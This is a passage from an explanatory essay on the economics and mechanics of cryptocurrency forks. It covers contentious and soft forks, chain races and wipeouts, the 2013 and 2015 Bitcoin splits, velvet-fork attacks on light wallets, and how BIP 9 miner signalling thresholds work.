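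Each round multiplies the remaining error by α/(2*p*), which is one half at *p* = 0.2. The error shrinks if *p* exceeds α/2, or 0.1, and grows if *p* is below that. At *p* = 0.05 each round doubles it, and the only split in which expectations match behaviour has 51.25% on the new branch. If users expect 55%, support rises to 59%, 66%, 81% and then 100%. If they expect 50%, support falls to zero.

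Partial adoption of a small rule change is unstable because users have little reason to prefer either rule and mostly want to be with the majority. With a bigger change, some users would join the new branch even if it were smaller, while others would stay on the old branch even if it became the smaller one.

A split also depends on how widely opinion is spread. With α at 0.2, users' ideals must extend more than √α, or about 0.45, to each side of the existing rule before any proposal can sustain a split. If ideals ranged only from −0.25 to 0.25, a small change in expectations would alter the choices of many more users. Proposals up to 0.4 would then end with everybody or nobody adopting, and proposals beyond 0.4 would attract no one.

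### How a majority can force a minority across

Thousands of cryptocurrencies exist, but a typical exchange lists only a few hundred. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that a branch is viable only if its share of users exceeds some minimum below one half. They also assume that everybody can foresee whether a branch will exceed that minimum. A contentious fork leaves two viable branches. In a non-contentious fork, the old branch would keep too few users to be viable, so everybody moves to the new one. In a null fork, the new branch would attract too few users, so everybody stays on the old one.

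With a minimum of 25%, the proposals at 0.2 and 0.5 lead to contentious forks, while those at 0.11 and 1 lead to null forks. If α were 0.5 or more, even the most popular proposal would not pass 25%, and no minority could sustain its own branch.

None of these proposals wins a majority, because the existing rule is in the middle of the users' ideals. Suppose instead that ideals range from −0.5 to 1.5 and the proposed rule is at 0.4. Judging by the rules alone, 65% of users prefer it. Because the new branch will also have more users, 70% would join it. The other 30% keep the old branch if a branch needs at least 25% of users, but have to move if it needs one third.

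For a user with an ideal of −0.5, the difference is large:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| **Everybody keeps the old rule** | −0.05 |
| **The user stays on the old branch with 30%** | −0.19 |
| **Everybody moves to the new rule** | −0.61 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as a majority coercing a minority. Whether or not it is fair, it is enough for exchanges not to list the minority's coin; nobody has to vote the minority down or block its software.

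The minimum also gives a proposer a reason to compromise. Suppose the proposer's ideal is 0.4, the minimum is 25%, and the proposer cares about company as much as the users do. Proposing 0.4 splits the users 70 to 30 and gives the proposer a utility of 0.14. Proposing just under 0.32 wins 75% of the users, and the rest join them because they are too few to sustain their own branch. This raises the proposer's utility to 0.19. A proposer with an ideal of 1 would not compromise, because proposing 1 and keeping half the users yields a utility of 0.1, while compromising at 0.32 yields −0.27.

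Minimums of 25% or a third simplify the arithmetic but seem much too high given past splits. Bitcoin Cash had a market value of around 10% of Bitcoin's in the two months after its split, according to Arruñada and Garicano, and Ethereum Classic's was 4.88% of Ethereum's in 2017. Both coins survived. Market value isn't the same as share of users, but these cases suggest that exchanges will trade the coin of quite a small minority.

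### Making the existing rules worse

A proposer can also win support by damaging the alternative. Ethereum's developers planned from the start to replace mining with proof of stake, a system in which people who lock up coins add the blocks. In August 2015, *Ethereum Protocol Update 1* (Tual, 2015) announced code, later known as the difficulty bomb, that would make blocks exponentially harder to find. Tual expected the effect to become noticeable after about a year. He expected the network to remain useful for another three or four months, then enter an "Ice Age" in which nobody could find a block. He said this guaranteed a hard fork within 16 months.

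In the example with ideals from −1 to 1, let *d* be a penalty on everyone who keeps the existing rule. The indifferent user is now at

*t* = (*p*² − *d*)/(2*p* − α).

The proposal at 0.2 had 40% support without a penalty. A penalty of 0.14 raises support to 75%, even though nobody likes the new rule any better than before. That is enough to make the old branch fail if the minimum is 25%.

Lee and colleagues suggest that the bomb may have helped the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, carry out six non-contentious forks between 2015 and 2019. The forks that delayed the bomb, including those of October 2017 and February 2019, also contained other changes. Anyone who disliked those changes had to accept them or find another way to avoid the Ice Age. This was convenient for the Foundation, but Tual said the bomb's purpose was the move to proof of stake. The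 idea that developers also wanted leverage over other upgrades is conjecture.

The switch took far longer than 16 months. Developers delayed the bomb again on 30 June 2022 (Locke, 2022), less than three months before Ethereum stopped using miners.

A determined minority can remove the difficulty bomb. Ethereum Classic inherited it in the 2016 split but had no plans to give up mining. Artamonov (2018) proposed in *ECIP 1041* to delete it at block 5,900,000, and CoinDesk reported in May 2018 that the change had taken effect (*Ethereum Classic Claims Successful Blockchain Fork*, 2018). In August 2022, miners planning to continue a proof-of-work branch of Ethereum said they had removed the bomb too (Fortune, 2022). The bomb's main effect on opponents is that they can't resist a change by doing nothing, but have to write their own hard fork and agree to run it.

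### Proposals meant to fail

Opponents of a change may also make a rival proposal that they know will fail. Lee and colleagues extend their model to two proposers and assume that users consider only one proposal, chosen by lottery. Each extra proposal therefore reduces the chance that users will consider the others.

Suppose an opponent of the earlier proposal at 0.4, which forces a minority onto the new branch, has an ideal of −0.5. If that proposal is the only one, the opponent's utility is −0.61. The opponent could propose a spoiler at −0.5, which would win about 3% support and leave everybody on the old branch, giving the opponent a utility of −0.05. If users are equally likely to consider either proposal, the opponent's expected utility rises to −0.33. The spoiler is therefore worth proposing if doing so lowers the opponent's utility by less than 0.28.

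Lee and colleagues use this to explain why Bitcoin has had so many failed forks, such as Bitcoin World and Bitcoin Ore. They cite a commentator who called such forks a distraction from progress, but offer no evidence that anyone launched these two to block another change. The forks' promoters may have been too optimistic, or may have hoped to sell some of the new coins before interest faded. A lottery is also a crude way to represent limited attention, since users can study two proposals and reject only the bad one.

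### What the freedom to split protects

Developers who write apps for a company's platform can't keep the old version when the company changes it. Arruñada and Garicano give the example of Apple's programming language Swift, whose third version required developers to rewrite existing code. A platform owner who ignores part of the burden on others will make too many changes, and developers who expect this will invest less, a problem economists call hold-up. Apple and Google usually show restraint to protect their reputations, but members of a blockchain have the additional protection that they can refuse an update and keep the old rules.

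But they can also refuse changes that would benefit the group. Suppose a blockchain has 100 members. A change is worth 6 to each of 60 members and nothing to the other 40, before subtracting 3 for anyone who adopts it. A network is worth 10 to each member if all 100 are on it, 9 if 60 are, 8 if 40 are, and nothing to a member who is alone. These invented numbers satisfy the conditions in Arruñada and Garicano's model.

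| Outcome | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody adopts** | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Only the 60 adopt** | 12 | 8 | 1,040 |
| **Everybody adopts** | 13 | 7 | 1,060 |

The total is highest when everyone adopts the new rules. But if the 40 can act together, they will keep the old rules, because that gives them 8 instead of 7. Arruñada and Garicano conclude that a decentralised network can reliably make only those changes that benefit everyone.

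In principle, the 60 could pay the 40 to agree. If each of the 60 paid 0.8, each of the 40 would receive 1.2, and everybody would be better off than in the split. Organising such payments among thousands of strangers is difficult. Some projects instead distribute coins at the start, hoping that a rise in the coin's price will compensate members who lose from later changes. Arruñada and Garicano doubt that this works for long, because early owners can sell their coins and nobody knows in advance who the losers will be.

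If members can only move alone, all three outcomes in the table are equilibria, as they can be in the miners' game, and the 40 may be stuck with 7 each. So the freedom to split protects people from exploitation only if they can leave together and form a viable branch. *Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2018) describes a similar trade-off, in which competition between forks prevents whoever keeps the ledger from overcharging but can also cause instability and coordination failures.

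Leaving may also be getting harder. *Disruptive Secession Displaced*, a study of the history of forks on the largest networks, finds that hard forks have become a less common way to leave as networks mature. One reason is that other businesses now build on these networks, including issuers of stablecoins, which are tokens designed to hold a fixed value such as one dollar. After a split, the tokens exist on both branches, but the issuer has only enough dollars to back one set.

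Arruñada and Garicano assume that network effects are strong enough to make any split wasteful. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, questioned this assumption in an essay for HackerNoon. If a network's value to each user rises in proportion to its size, as with G(*q*) = *q*, someone who leaves a larger branch for a smaller one harms more people than they help. If the value rises with the logarithm of size, the total harm to those left behind equals the total benefit to those on the smaller branch. Buterin thought the logarithm more realistic, because another million users matter less to a network that already has a billion.

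A split can raise average utility even with G(*q*) = *q*. In the example with ideals from −1 to 1, the split at 0.2 lowers average utility by 0.016, because users lose more from being on separate branches than the adopters gain from the better rule. The split at 0.5 raises average utility by about 0.05 despite having fewer supporters, so popularity is a poor guide to whether a split is worthwhile.

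### Owning coins on both branches

Unlike users in these models, real coin owners don't have to give up one branch to choose the other, because a split leaves them with coins on both. *A Normative Dual-value Theory for Bitcoin and other Cryptocurrencies* (2019) points out that this helped Bitcoin Cash get around Bitcoin's network effect. The new coin began with millions of potential users who already owned it, whereas an entirely new currency has to find its first owners.

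Owning a coin doesn't imply supporting its rules. When Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, some miners continued the old system on a branch whose coin was ETHW. The investment company Grayscale received rights to more than three million ETHW and planned to sell them, according to Outlook Business' *Ethereum’s Forked Version (ETHW) Gets Industry Support, But Market Yet To Respond*. Forkast reported that many other recipients also appeared to sell quickly. The coin briefly rose from $34.08 to $51.35 and then fell to $16.39, according to Blockworks' *ETHW Token Surges and Plummets Before Its Launch*. People who never intended to use a branch can lower the price of its coin by selling, which makes the branch harder to sustain.

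ETHW also shows that a branch can be partly viable. FTX, OKX and a few other exchanges traded it from the start. Binance agreed to distribute the coin to its customers but did not promise to list it. The index provider CF Benchmarks decided that the branch did not meet its criteria for a regulated price index (*Why there won't be a regulated ETH Proof of Work Benchmark*, 2022). A branch with this partial support has a market, but a thinner one than it would have if every exchange and index provider supported it.

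Lee and colleagues also give every user the same weight, although a custodian may hold coins for millions of people. In the simulations of *Quantifying Bitcoin Network Resilience Through Critical Scenario Discovery*, changing three features of individual users' behaviour had no effect on any outcome in 36 scenarios, partly because the simulation weights participants by their economic importance. Users who pooled their holdings and acted as a bloc would count in the same way as an exchange or payment company. A minority of a given size may therefore be much better able to sustain a branch if its members own a lot of coins and can agree on how to use them.

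## Tighter rules, looser rules and what partial adoption does to each

In the miners' game, each side of a split rejects the other's blocks. But Notland and colleagues found that most of Bitcoin's rule changes have been soft forks, which cause rejection in only one direction because old nodes still accept blocks made under the new rules. A hard fork can reverse this, so that old nodes reject new blocks while upgraded nodes still accept old ones. Whether partial adoption ends in one chain or two depends largely on which side is stricter and which has more hash power.

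### A race between two branches

In the earlier example, the block size limit is cut from 1 MB to 0.5 MB. Suppose miners with a share *h* of all hash power enforce the new limit. When a miner on old software publishes a 0.8 MB block, others on old software build on it, while the enforcers keep building on the block before it, which leaves their branch one block behind.

The next block found on either branch comes from the enforcers with probability *h*. If their branch ever gets ahead, old nodes switch to it and a single chain remains. If it never does, the enforcers remain on a branch that nobody else follows.

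Let *q* be the probability that the enforcers ever gain one block on the other branch. They may do so with the very next block, which has probability *h*. Otherwise they fall one block further back and have to gain two, which has probability *q*². Therefore

*q* = *h* + (1 − *h*)*q*².

The solutions are 1 and *h*/(1 − *h*). The first applies if *h* is at least one half, and the second if it is less. The probability that a minority ever makes up a deficit of *z* blocks is therefore

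(*h*/(1 − *h*))ᶻ.

Enforcers with 45% of the hash power who fall six blocks behind have about a 30% chance of ever catching up. Nodes usually keep their current branch in a tie, so the enforcers need to get ahead, and their chance of doing that is only about 25%.

A majority gains an average of 2*h* − 1 blocks for each block anyone finds, so closing a gap of *z* blocks takes an average of *z*/(2*h* − 1) blocks. At 55%, closing a six-block gap takes an average of 60 blocks, or ten hours. The next table gives the same calculation for other shares, assuming difficulty stays the same on both branches.

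| Hash power enforcing the new rule | Chance of making up six blocks | Average time needed |
|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 0.1% | |
| **40%** | 9% | |
| **45%** | 30% | |
| **49%** | 79% | |
| **51%** | 100% | 50 hours |
| **55%** | 100% | 10 hours |
| **75%** | 100% | 2 hours |

A narrow majority enforcing the tighter rules eventually wins, but the other miners can lose a lot of money. If the enforcers have 51% of the mining power, the other branch is 153 blocks long on average by the time they catch up. Discarding those blocks would cost the miners who produced them about $29 million at the block reward of late November 2026.

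A minority of enforcers can win some of these races too. Just after the first 0.8 MB block, they have to gain two blocks to get ahead, and with 45% of the hash power they have a 67% chance of doing so. But winning restores the single chain only until the next oversized block starts another race. At 45%, they lose one race in three on average, and a single loss cuts them off for good unless more miners join them. With 25% of the hash power, they have an 89% chance of losing the first race.

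These races start only when somebody makes a block that breaks the new rule. If nobody does, a minority can enforce a soft fork for months without any visible effect.

### The risk of a wipeout

*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) points out that a soft fork puts people on old software at risk because their nodes may accept a block that enforcing nodes reject. If the enforcing chain later gets ahead, the old nodes discard every block on their side of the split, which is sometimes called a wipeout.

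Merchants often wait for six confirmations, meaning the block with the payment has five more on top of it. This is weak protection if 55% of hash power enforces the new rule. A payment in the first 0.8 MB block has about a 34% chance of reaching six confirmations before the enforcers' chain gets ahead, which it always does eventually.

Most ordinary payments survive a wipeout, because miners can include the same transactions in the other branch. A merchant loses money if the customer has sent the same coins to somebody else on the enforcing branch. Miners lose their rewards, and anyone who has accepted those coins as payment loses them too.

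A wipeout can happen long after a split. Suppose 30% of hash power enforces the rule for a week, which leaves its branch about 400 blocks behind. If support then rises to 60%, the enforcers need another two weeks on average to catch up, ignoring changes in difficulty. Old nodes would then discard about 1,500 blocks, or three weeks of history. The 100-block wait before miners can spend a reward would be far too short to keep rewards from the discarded blocks out of circulation.

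People on the enforcing branch don't face this danger, because their nodes reject the other branch however much work it has. Buyers who think the enforcers may eventually gain a majority should therefore pay less for coins from the looser branch. A lower price gives miners a reason to leave that branch, which makes a wipeout more likely. This is the best argument that enforcing a soft fork is the safe choice, even for a miner who doesn't care about the rule.

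But the argument holds only if the enforcers have a realistic chance of becoming a majority. The pseudonymous orangesurf, in *BIP110 Monitor & Simulator*, made this point about BIP-110, a soft fork that had little support from miners before it split the chain in August 2026. If 5% of hash power enforces a rule and falls six blocks behind, its chance of ever catching up is about one in 47 million. In that case, the looser branch is the safe one. The enforcers risk mining coins that few people will buy, and anyone running an enforcing node can't see payments on the chain that nearly everyone else uses.

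### Coins that only the new rules protect

Some soft forks add a new way to lock coins. Old software doesn't understand the new lock and may let anyone take the coins behind it. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* warns that these coins become a bounty if too few people enforce the new rules. In its example, users lock up 200 bitcoins, and someone takes them all in one transaction that is valid under the old rules.

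At late-November prices, 200 bitcoins would be worth about $11.8 million, or 63 times the reward for a block. The thief could offer part of this as a transaction fee to whichever miner included the theft in a block. Enforcing nodes would reject that block and old nodes would accept it, so the chain would split. Miners might switch sides during the race, because a large bounty could pay them to support the theft.

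According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, this risk is highest when only a minority of exchanges, custodians and payment companies have upgraded. Miners who build on the block containing the theft can then still sell their rewards. A soft fork can therefore be fragile even if most miners enforce it at first. A soft fork that lowers the block size limit doesn't have this problem, because nobody relies on the limit to protect their coins.

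### Why a hard fork works the other way round

When miners raise the limit from 1 MB to 2 MB instead, those who haven't upgraded are the strict ones.

If miners with 40% of the hash power have upgraded and one of them publishes a 1.5 MB block, the other miners ignore it. The old-rule branch gets ahead after ten blocks on average, and the upgraded nodes switch to it. The upgraded miners lose some rewards, but the chain doesn't stay split.

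If miners with 60% of the computing power have upgraded to allow larger blocks, their chain will eventually stay ahead, but old nodes still won't accept it. Even a tiny minority of miners can keep the old branch going if they continue to mine on it.

The outcomes below assume that both groups keep mining and that someone publishes a block that only one side accepts.

| Type of change | Adopters have most hash power | Adopters have a minority |
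|---|---|---|
| **Soft fork** | One chain under the new rules | Lasting split |
| **Hard fork that only loosens the rules** | Lasting split | One chain under the old rules |
| **Bilateral fork** | Lasting split | Lasting split |

A reorganisation can still erase the new branch after a majority of miners adopts a looser rule. With 60% of hash power on the new rule, the old-rule miners have a 44% chance of overtaking the first 1.5 MB block. If they later attract enough hash power for their branch to overtake the new one, upgraded nodes will switch back to the old branch, even weeks after the split.

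The supporters of a hard fork can prevent this by making it bilateral, so that upgraded nodes reject the old branch however long it grows. After a soft fork, users of the looser branch could protect themselves similarly by adding a rule that the enforcing branch breaks. In both cases, the branches can no longer reunite automatically.

### How miners undid a hard fork in March 2013

The accidental split of March 2013 was a hard fork that loosened the rules. Version 0.7 of the software and earlier used a database that could lock only a limited number of entries at once, while version 0.8 used one without this limit. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Network Shaken by Blockchain Fork* (2013) explains that block 225,430 affected over 5,000 transactions and needed two locks for each, which exceeded the old limit of 10,000. Many older nodes therefore rejected the block.

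The limit had become a consensus rule by accident. It was also inconsistent, according to *March 2013 Chain Fork Post-Mortem* (Andresen, 2013), because the number of locks a block needed could vary from node to node. Developers had tested blocks of the maximum size but hadn't realised that a smaller block could need more locks. In the week before the split, miners had also been encouraged to make larger blocks.

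Andresen puts the share of hash power on the 0.8 branch at around 60%, while Princeton CITP's *Analyzing the 2013 Bitcoin fork* estimates about two thirds. Asking everybody else to upgrade would have left anyone who missed the message on the 0.7 branch, although the old software was already displaying a warning that they might need to upgrade. The developer Pieter Wuille pointed out that merchants on old software would be vulnerable even if 90% of hash power moved to 0.8.

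Going back to 0.7 was safer because nodes on 0.8 accepted both branches. Those nodes would switch to the 0.7 branch once it had more work, without their owners doing anything. Only enough miners to give that branch a majority had to go back, and most miners on 0.8 belonged to pools whose operators the developers could reach.

Slush, another large pool, went back to 0.7 along with BTC Guild. Princeton CITP estimates that BTC Guild had between 20% and 30% of all hash power. If it had 25% and the 0.7 branch had started with a third, BTC Guild's move alone would have raised that branch's share to 58%.

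The change took several hours, and the 0.8 branch's lead grew to 13 blocks. With 58% of hash power, the 0.7 branch would have needed another 78 blocks on average, or thirteen hours, to catch up. Instead, it found sixteen blocks while the other branch found three, and caught up at 06:19 GMT on 12 March. This suggests that around 84% of hash power had moved to it by then, although nineteen blocks are too few for a precise estimate.

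Miners gave up rewards worth about $26,000 on the 0.8 branch, according to Bitcoin Magazine. The payment company OKPay also lost $10,000 when a customer spent the same coins twice. The 0.8 branch had confirmed the payment to OKPay, but the 0.7 branch included a conflicting one. Andresen thinks the pools probably lost their lists of waiting transactions, including the original payment, when they downgraded. The customer was only experimenting and made the details public. Major exchanges had suspended deposits, which helped limit further losses.

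Vitalik Buterin thought that if the developers had done nothing, Bitcoin would have carried on and users of 0.7 would only have had to upgrade. Princeton CITP argues that the split would have lasted for days because many miners left their machines unattended, giving thieves time to exploit it. The second view is more convincing, because a majority on 0.8 could not have ended the split by itself, however much work it added.

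Developers later gave five months' notice before removing the old limit, which made the same change much less disruptive. They released version 0.8.1, which for the next two months rejected blocks likely to exceed the limit, and urged people on older versions to upgrade or change their settings. On 16 August 2013, the network accepted a block that unpatched nodes couldn't handle, and those nodes split off.

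### Changes that never reject a block

A velvet fork avoids these races. Upgraded miners add extra data to their blocks, usually in the coinbase transaction, and everybody else ignores it. Upgraded miners must also accept blocks in which the data is missing or false. Because no node rejects a block over the new data, any share of miners can adopt the change without splitting the chain. CoinDesk's *Velvet Forks* (2018) presented this as a possible way to avoid the politics that delay major changes.

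*CoinPrune* (2021) proposes a way to save storage space in Bitcoin. New nodes would start from a recent snapshot instead of the full history, and upgraded miners would confirm in their blocks that the snapshot was correct. CoinPrune nodes wouldn't reject a block that confirmed a false snapshot, so honest miners would have to publish correct confirmations faster than dishonest miners published false ones. The system can start with any number of upgraded miners, but it works only if enough honest miners take part.

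A velvet fork can add information but can't forbid anything. It couldn't lower the block size limit, since upgraded miners would have to keep accepting larger blocks. SegWit, the 2017 soft fork that moved signatures to a separate part of the block, couldn't have been a velvet fork either. Old software doesn't check the signatures for SegWit coins, so those coins are safe only if nodes reject blocks that spend them without valid signatures.

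People who use the extra data can also disagree about what it means. Zamyatin, Stifter and colleagues note in *A Wild Velvet Fork Appears! Inclusive Blockchain Protocol Changes in Practice* (2018) that changing the rules of a system built on top of a blockchain can cause a logical fork. For example, a company might record ownership of its tokens in Bitcoin transactions and then change how its software reads them. Users who update and users who don't may then disagree about who owns a token, even though they agree about who owns each bitcoin.

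### How false data can fool a light wallet

The best-studied velvet forks are meant to help superlight clients, which are wallets that check payments by downloading only a small sample of blocks. Ordinary light wallets need the header of every block, and these headers came to more than 4 GB for Ethereum in 2020. To check that the sampled blocks belong to the same chain, a superlight client needs links between blocks that may be far apart, and upgraded miners would add these links.

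Researchers had assumed that superlight clients would be as safe with a velvet fork as with a soft fork. *The Velvet Path to Superlight Blockchain Clients* (Kiayias, Polydouri and Zindros, 2020) disproved this with an attack called chain-sewing. The attacker mines a private branch containing a fraudulent payment, then adds a block to the public chain with a false link to that branch. Other miners have to accept the block because the link isn't part of the consensus rules. When they build on it, their work appears to support the fraudulent payment. The attacker can then show a wallet a sample of blocks that seems to have more work behind it than the honest sample.

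Polydouri (2020), in *A Study on Superlight Blockchain Clients under Velvet Fork*, simulated an attack on superlight wallets by someone with 20% of the hash power. It succeeded about 26% of the time, compared with under 1% for the best previously known attack. Requiring a larger sample of blocks, the usual way to make these wallets safer, didn't help. Nodes that check the whole chain are immune, so the attack can cheat users of the new wallets without harming anyone who ignored the change.

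The proposed fix is for honest miners to link only to blocks whose own links are correct. Wallets then follow these links and ignore the rest. Kiayias and colleagues proved this secure as long as the attacker has less than a third as much hash power as the honest miners who have upgraded. If those miners have 30% of all hash power, the attacker must have less than 10%, and if they have only 3%, an attacker with 1% is too strong. A few miners can adopt a velvet fork without splitting the chain, but wallets that rely on so few miners aren't safe.

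Polydouri tried to design a version secure against an attacker almost as powerful as the upgraded honest miners. She concluded that this is probably impossible if the proofs have to stay short, though her argument is informal.

FlyClient, a superlight client that samples blocks at random, has the same weakness. *On the deployment of FlyClient as a velvet fork* (Nemoz and Zamyatin, 2021) describes how an attacker with a small fraction of the hash power could spend coins twice or make FlyClient users accept coins that don't exist. The paper proposes three fixes, which don't necessarily require a majority of miners to be honest and up to date.

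## Signals and thresholds: how miners learn that enough others will follow

Miners who want to forbid something can't use a velvet fork, so they need to know that most of the hash power will enforce the new rule with them. Otherwise they may split from the rest of the network. Bitcoin's developers therefore write software that lets miners announce their readiness in the blocks they find, and that enforces a rule only after enough blocks carry the announcement.

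### A promise that depends on other promises

A miner signals by setting one bit in a block's header. According to Bitcoin Core's *version bits miners faq* (2016), the bit means the miner can check blocks against the new rule. It works as a promise to enforce the rule if enough others will.

Such a promise removes most of the risk of going first. Suppose the six miners from the earlier game each have a private benefit *b* of 0.25, and the new rules take effect only if all six signal. In that game, a miner that adopted the rules alone earned nothing, but a miner that signals alone still earns 1 a block because the old rules still apply. If the other five have already signalled, its signal raises its earnings from 1 to 1.25. Signalling can therefore help a miner and can't hurt it, provided that everyone who signals keeps the promise.

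Not signaling can still be an equilibrium. If two or more miners don't signal, none of them can bring about the change alone, so none has much reason to signal. Jorge Timón made this point in reply to Corallo (2020), in *Modern Soft Fork Activation*, arguing that a proposal can fail through miners' apathy as well as their objections.

Honest signalling also takes work, because the miner has to install and test new software first. A miner who considers every level of participation equally likely sees only a 5% chance that signals will reach a 95% threshold. By Shin's formula, the change would have to be worth 20 times the effort of preparing for it. Here it would have to be worth even more, because a miner who does nothing still benefits if the others reach the threshold. It is easier to set the bit now and do the work later, or never, which developers call false signalling.

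### How BIP 9 counts the signals

Bitcoin's developers describe proposed changes in numbered documents called Bitcoin Improvement Proposals, or BIPs. BIP 34 introduced an early form of signalling, in which miners raised the version number of their blocks. *Version bits with timeout and delay* (Wuille, Todd and colleagues, 2015), known as BIP 9, pointed out two problems with this method. It could handle only one change at a time, and it gave a proposal no way to fail, so one stalled change would hold up all later ones. BIP 9 gives each proposal a deadline and its own bit in the version number, with room for 29 proposals at once.

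A node whose software includes the proposal takes it through these states:

| State | What the node does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined** | Ignores the bit | The start time, about a month after the software's release |
| **Started** | Counts signalling blocks in each period of 2,016 | Lock-in if at least 1,916 blocks (95%) signal, or failure at the timeout, a year after the start |
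| **Locked in** | Waits, without enforcing the rule | The end of one more period, about two weeks |
| **Active** | Rejects blocks that break the rule | Nothing |
| **Failed** | Drops the proposal | Nothing |

The periods are the ones Bitcoin uses for difficulty retargets, and each count starts from zero, so luck plays a small part. If miners with 94% of the hash power signal, they have about a 2.5% chance of finding 1,916 blocks in any one period, but a roughly even chance of doing so at least once in the year's 26 periods. With 93%, their chance over the whole year is well under 1%.

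Lock-in is final unless a very deep reorganisation undoes it. BIP 9 recommends that miners keep signalling during the two-week wait so that the level of support stays visible, but the rule becomes active even if all of them stop. The wait gives the remaining miners and node owners time to upgrade. Nodes that don't recognise the proposal can still detect that an unknown change has locked in, and under BIP 9 their software should warn the owner prominently.

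### What a high threshold buys

Since signals can be false, a threshold needs a margin. Suppose a share *s* of blocks signal, a fraction *f* of the signallers fail to enforce the rule, and nobody else enforces it. The enforcers then have *s*(1 − *f*) of the hash power, which is a majority if

*f* < 1 − 1/(2*s*).

At a 55% threshold, miners enforcing the new rule lose their majority if about 9% of those who signalled for it don't enforce it, compared with about 47% at a 95% threshold.

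A high threshold also makes any split shorter if the signals are honest. After an invalid block, enforcers with 95% of the hash power need an average of 2.2 blocks to get ahead, compared with 20 at 55%. With a high threshold, fewer miners remain on old software, so an invalid block is also less likely.

### The split of July 2015

Bitcoin nearly used up the whole margin in July 2015. BIP 66, a soft fork, tightened the signature format so that Bitcoin would no longer depend on how an outside software library read signatures. It used BIP 34's signalling method. Once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks had the new version number, upgraded nodes would reject any block with an old one.

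Bitcoin Optech's *Soft fork activation* records that signals reached this threshold on 4 July, at block 363,725, and that upgraded nodes began enforcing the rule immediately. At block 363,731, a miner that hadn't upgraded published a block with the old version number. This was bound to happen soon, because if 5% of hash power is on old software, one block in 20 has the old number on average.

The other 95% should have ignored the block, but miners built five more on top of it. According to Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks*, BTC Nuggets mined the first invalid block, F2Pool mined four of the next five, and AntPool mined the other. A second split the following day began with a block from MegaBigPower and reached three blocks.

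The pools were extending blocks they hadn't checked. Peter Todd, a developer, explained why in *Fork of invalid blocks due to BIP66 violations* (Raystonn, 2015), a mailing-list discussion that began during the split. A block's header often reaches a miner seconds, or tens of seconds, before the miner can receive and check the whole block. Some miners had modified their software to start work on the next block as soon as they saw the header. The blocks they produced this way contained no payments, because they didn't yet know which payments the previous block had included.

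Checking the header alone would have been enough this time, since it contained the version number. Another participant, Tier Nolan, was shocked that the pools had no safeguard. He suggested that miners build on an unchecked header only if they had fully checked the block before it. That would have stopped the invalid branch after one or two blocks.

CoinDesk (2015) reported an estimate that the split cost F2Pool, AntPool and BTC Nuggets $50,000 in revenue. Old nodes and some light wallets displayed as many as six confirmations for payments on a branch that then disappeared. The harm to users could have been worse, but only the first of the branch's six blocks contained any payments, 98 in all.

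Skipping the check may have been profitable for the pools even after these losses. If it saves ten seconds per block, a pool gains about 1.7% more useful mining time. A pool with 20% of the hash power would then earn an extra block roughly every two days and make up for four lost blocks in a little over a week. The pool keeps this gain, while people with light wallets bear part of the risk.

The developer Gregory Maxwell estimated during the split that nearly a majority of hash power was mining without full checks. He said developers had known about this kind of failure, and that it was part of the reason the threshold was so high. If 45% of signallers had not been checking, a 95% threshold would still have left 52% of hash power enforcing the rule, while a 75% threshold would have left only 41%. These figures slightly overstate the danger, because miners who don't check blocks switch to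 the valid branch as soon as it has more work.

Two months later, Russell (2015) circulated a draft of BIP 9, *Version bits with timeout and delay*, that added the wait between lock-in and enforcement. A wait might have given BTC Nuggets time to upgrade before its old software produced an invalid block, but it would not have made other pools check blocks as they had promised.

### Thresholds as voting rules

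A high threshold also lets a few miners block a change that most miners want. *Voting Games to Model Protocol Stability and Security of Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, 2023) treats each count of signals as a vote, called the Rule Game. A pool's weight is its share of hash power, and a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches the threshold. A pool is a blocker if no coalition can win without it. With a threshold *q*, any pool with a share above 1 − *q* is a blocker.

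Coleman preventive power measures a pool's influence as the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the pool left. It ranges from 0 for a pool whose vote never matters to 1 for a blocker.

Suppose seven pools have 30%, 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% and 5% of the hash power. The table compares their power to veto a rule change with the margin for false signals.

| Threshold | Pools with a veto | Signallers who can fail before enforcers lose their majority |
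|---|---|---|
| **55%** | None | 9% |
| **75%** | 30% | 33% |
| **90%** | 30%, 20%, 15%, 12% | 44% |
| **95%** | 30%, 20%, 15%, 12%, 10%, 8% | 47% |

At a 95% threshold, a change passes only if the six largest of the seven pools all support it. The smallest pool therefore has no influence, while the pool with 8% has as much as the pool with 30%. At 90%, the change can pass without any one of the three smallest pools, but any two of them can block it together, and each of the three has a preventive power of 0.5. At 55%, no single pool has a veto, but the two largest can block a change together.

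Raising the threshold from 55% to 75% adds 24 percentage points to the safety margin and creates one veto, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds only three points and creates two more. The second increase therefore adds little protection against false signals relative to the vetoes it creates. But it also halves the hash power that may still be on old software, which matters for a change like BIP 66 that made every block from an old miner invalid.

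Bhattacherjee and Sarkar apply their game to the blocks that miners found between July 2021 and June 2022. Seven identified pools each found more than 5% of them, from SlushPool with 5.5% to AntPool with 15.4%. Each of the seven could therefore block a change on its own at a 95% threshold. At 90%, only AntPool, F2Pool, ViaBTC and Binance could.

The paper instead reports that the number of blockers falls from seven to none as more of the unidentified miners, who found about a quarter of the blocks, support the change. This contradicts the paper's definitions. All the miners other than AntPool together had less than 85% of the blocks, so AntPool had a veto whatever the unidentified miners did. The published figures fit a calculation that sets the threshold at 95% of the identified pools' blocks and then counts unidentified supporters' blocks toward it. A fifth of the unidentified miners could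 have blocked any change by themselves by refusing to support it.

The paper is more useful on how signalling differs from an ordinary vote. A motion that fails in a parliament usually isn't voted on again, but under BIP 9 miners vote every two weeks for up to a year. They may also vote on several proposals at once. A miner who cares little about one change could offer to signal for it in return for support on another, so the power to block a change is useful in bargaining even to a pool that doesn't object to it.

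A majority of miners can override a veto by agreeing among themselves to act at a lower level of support. According to a message in *Modern Soft Fork Activation*, miners did this during the 2017 dispute over SegWit, when they used BIP 91 to reduce the required share from 95% to 80%.

### Taproot's Speedy Trial

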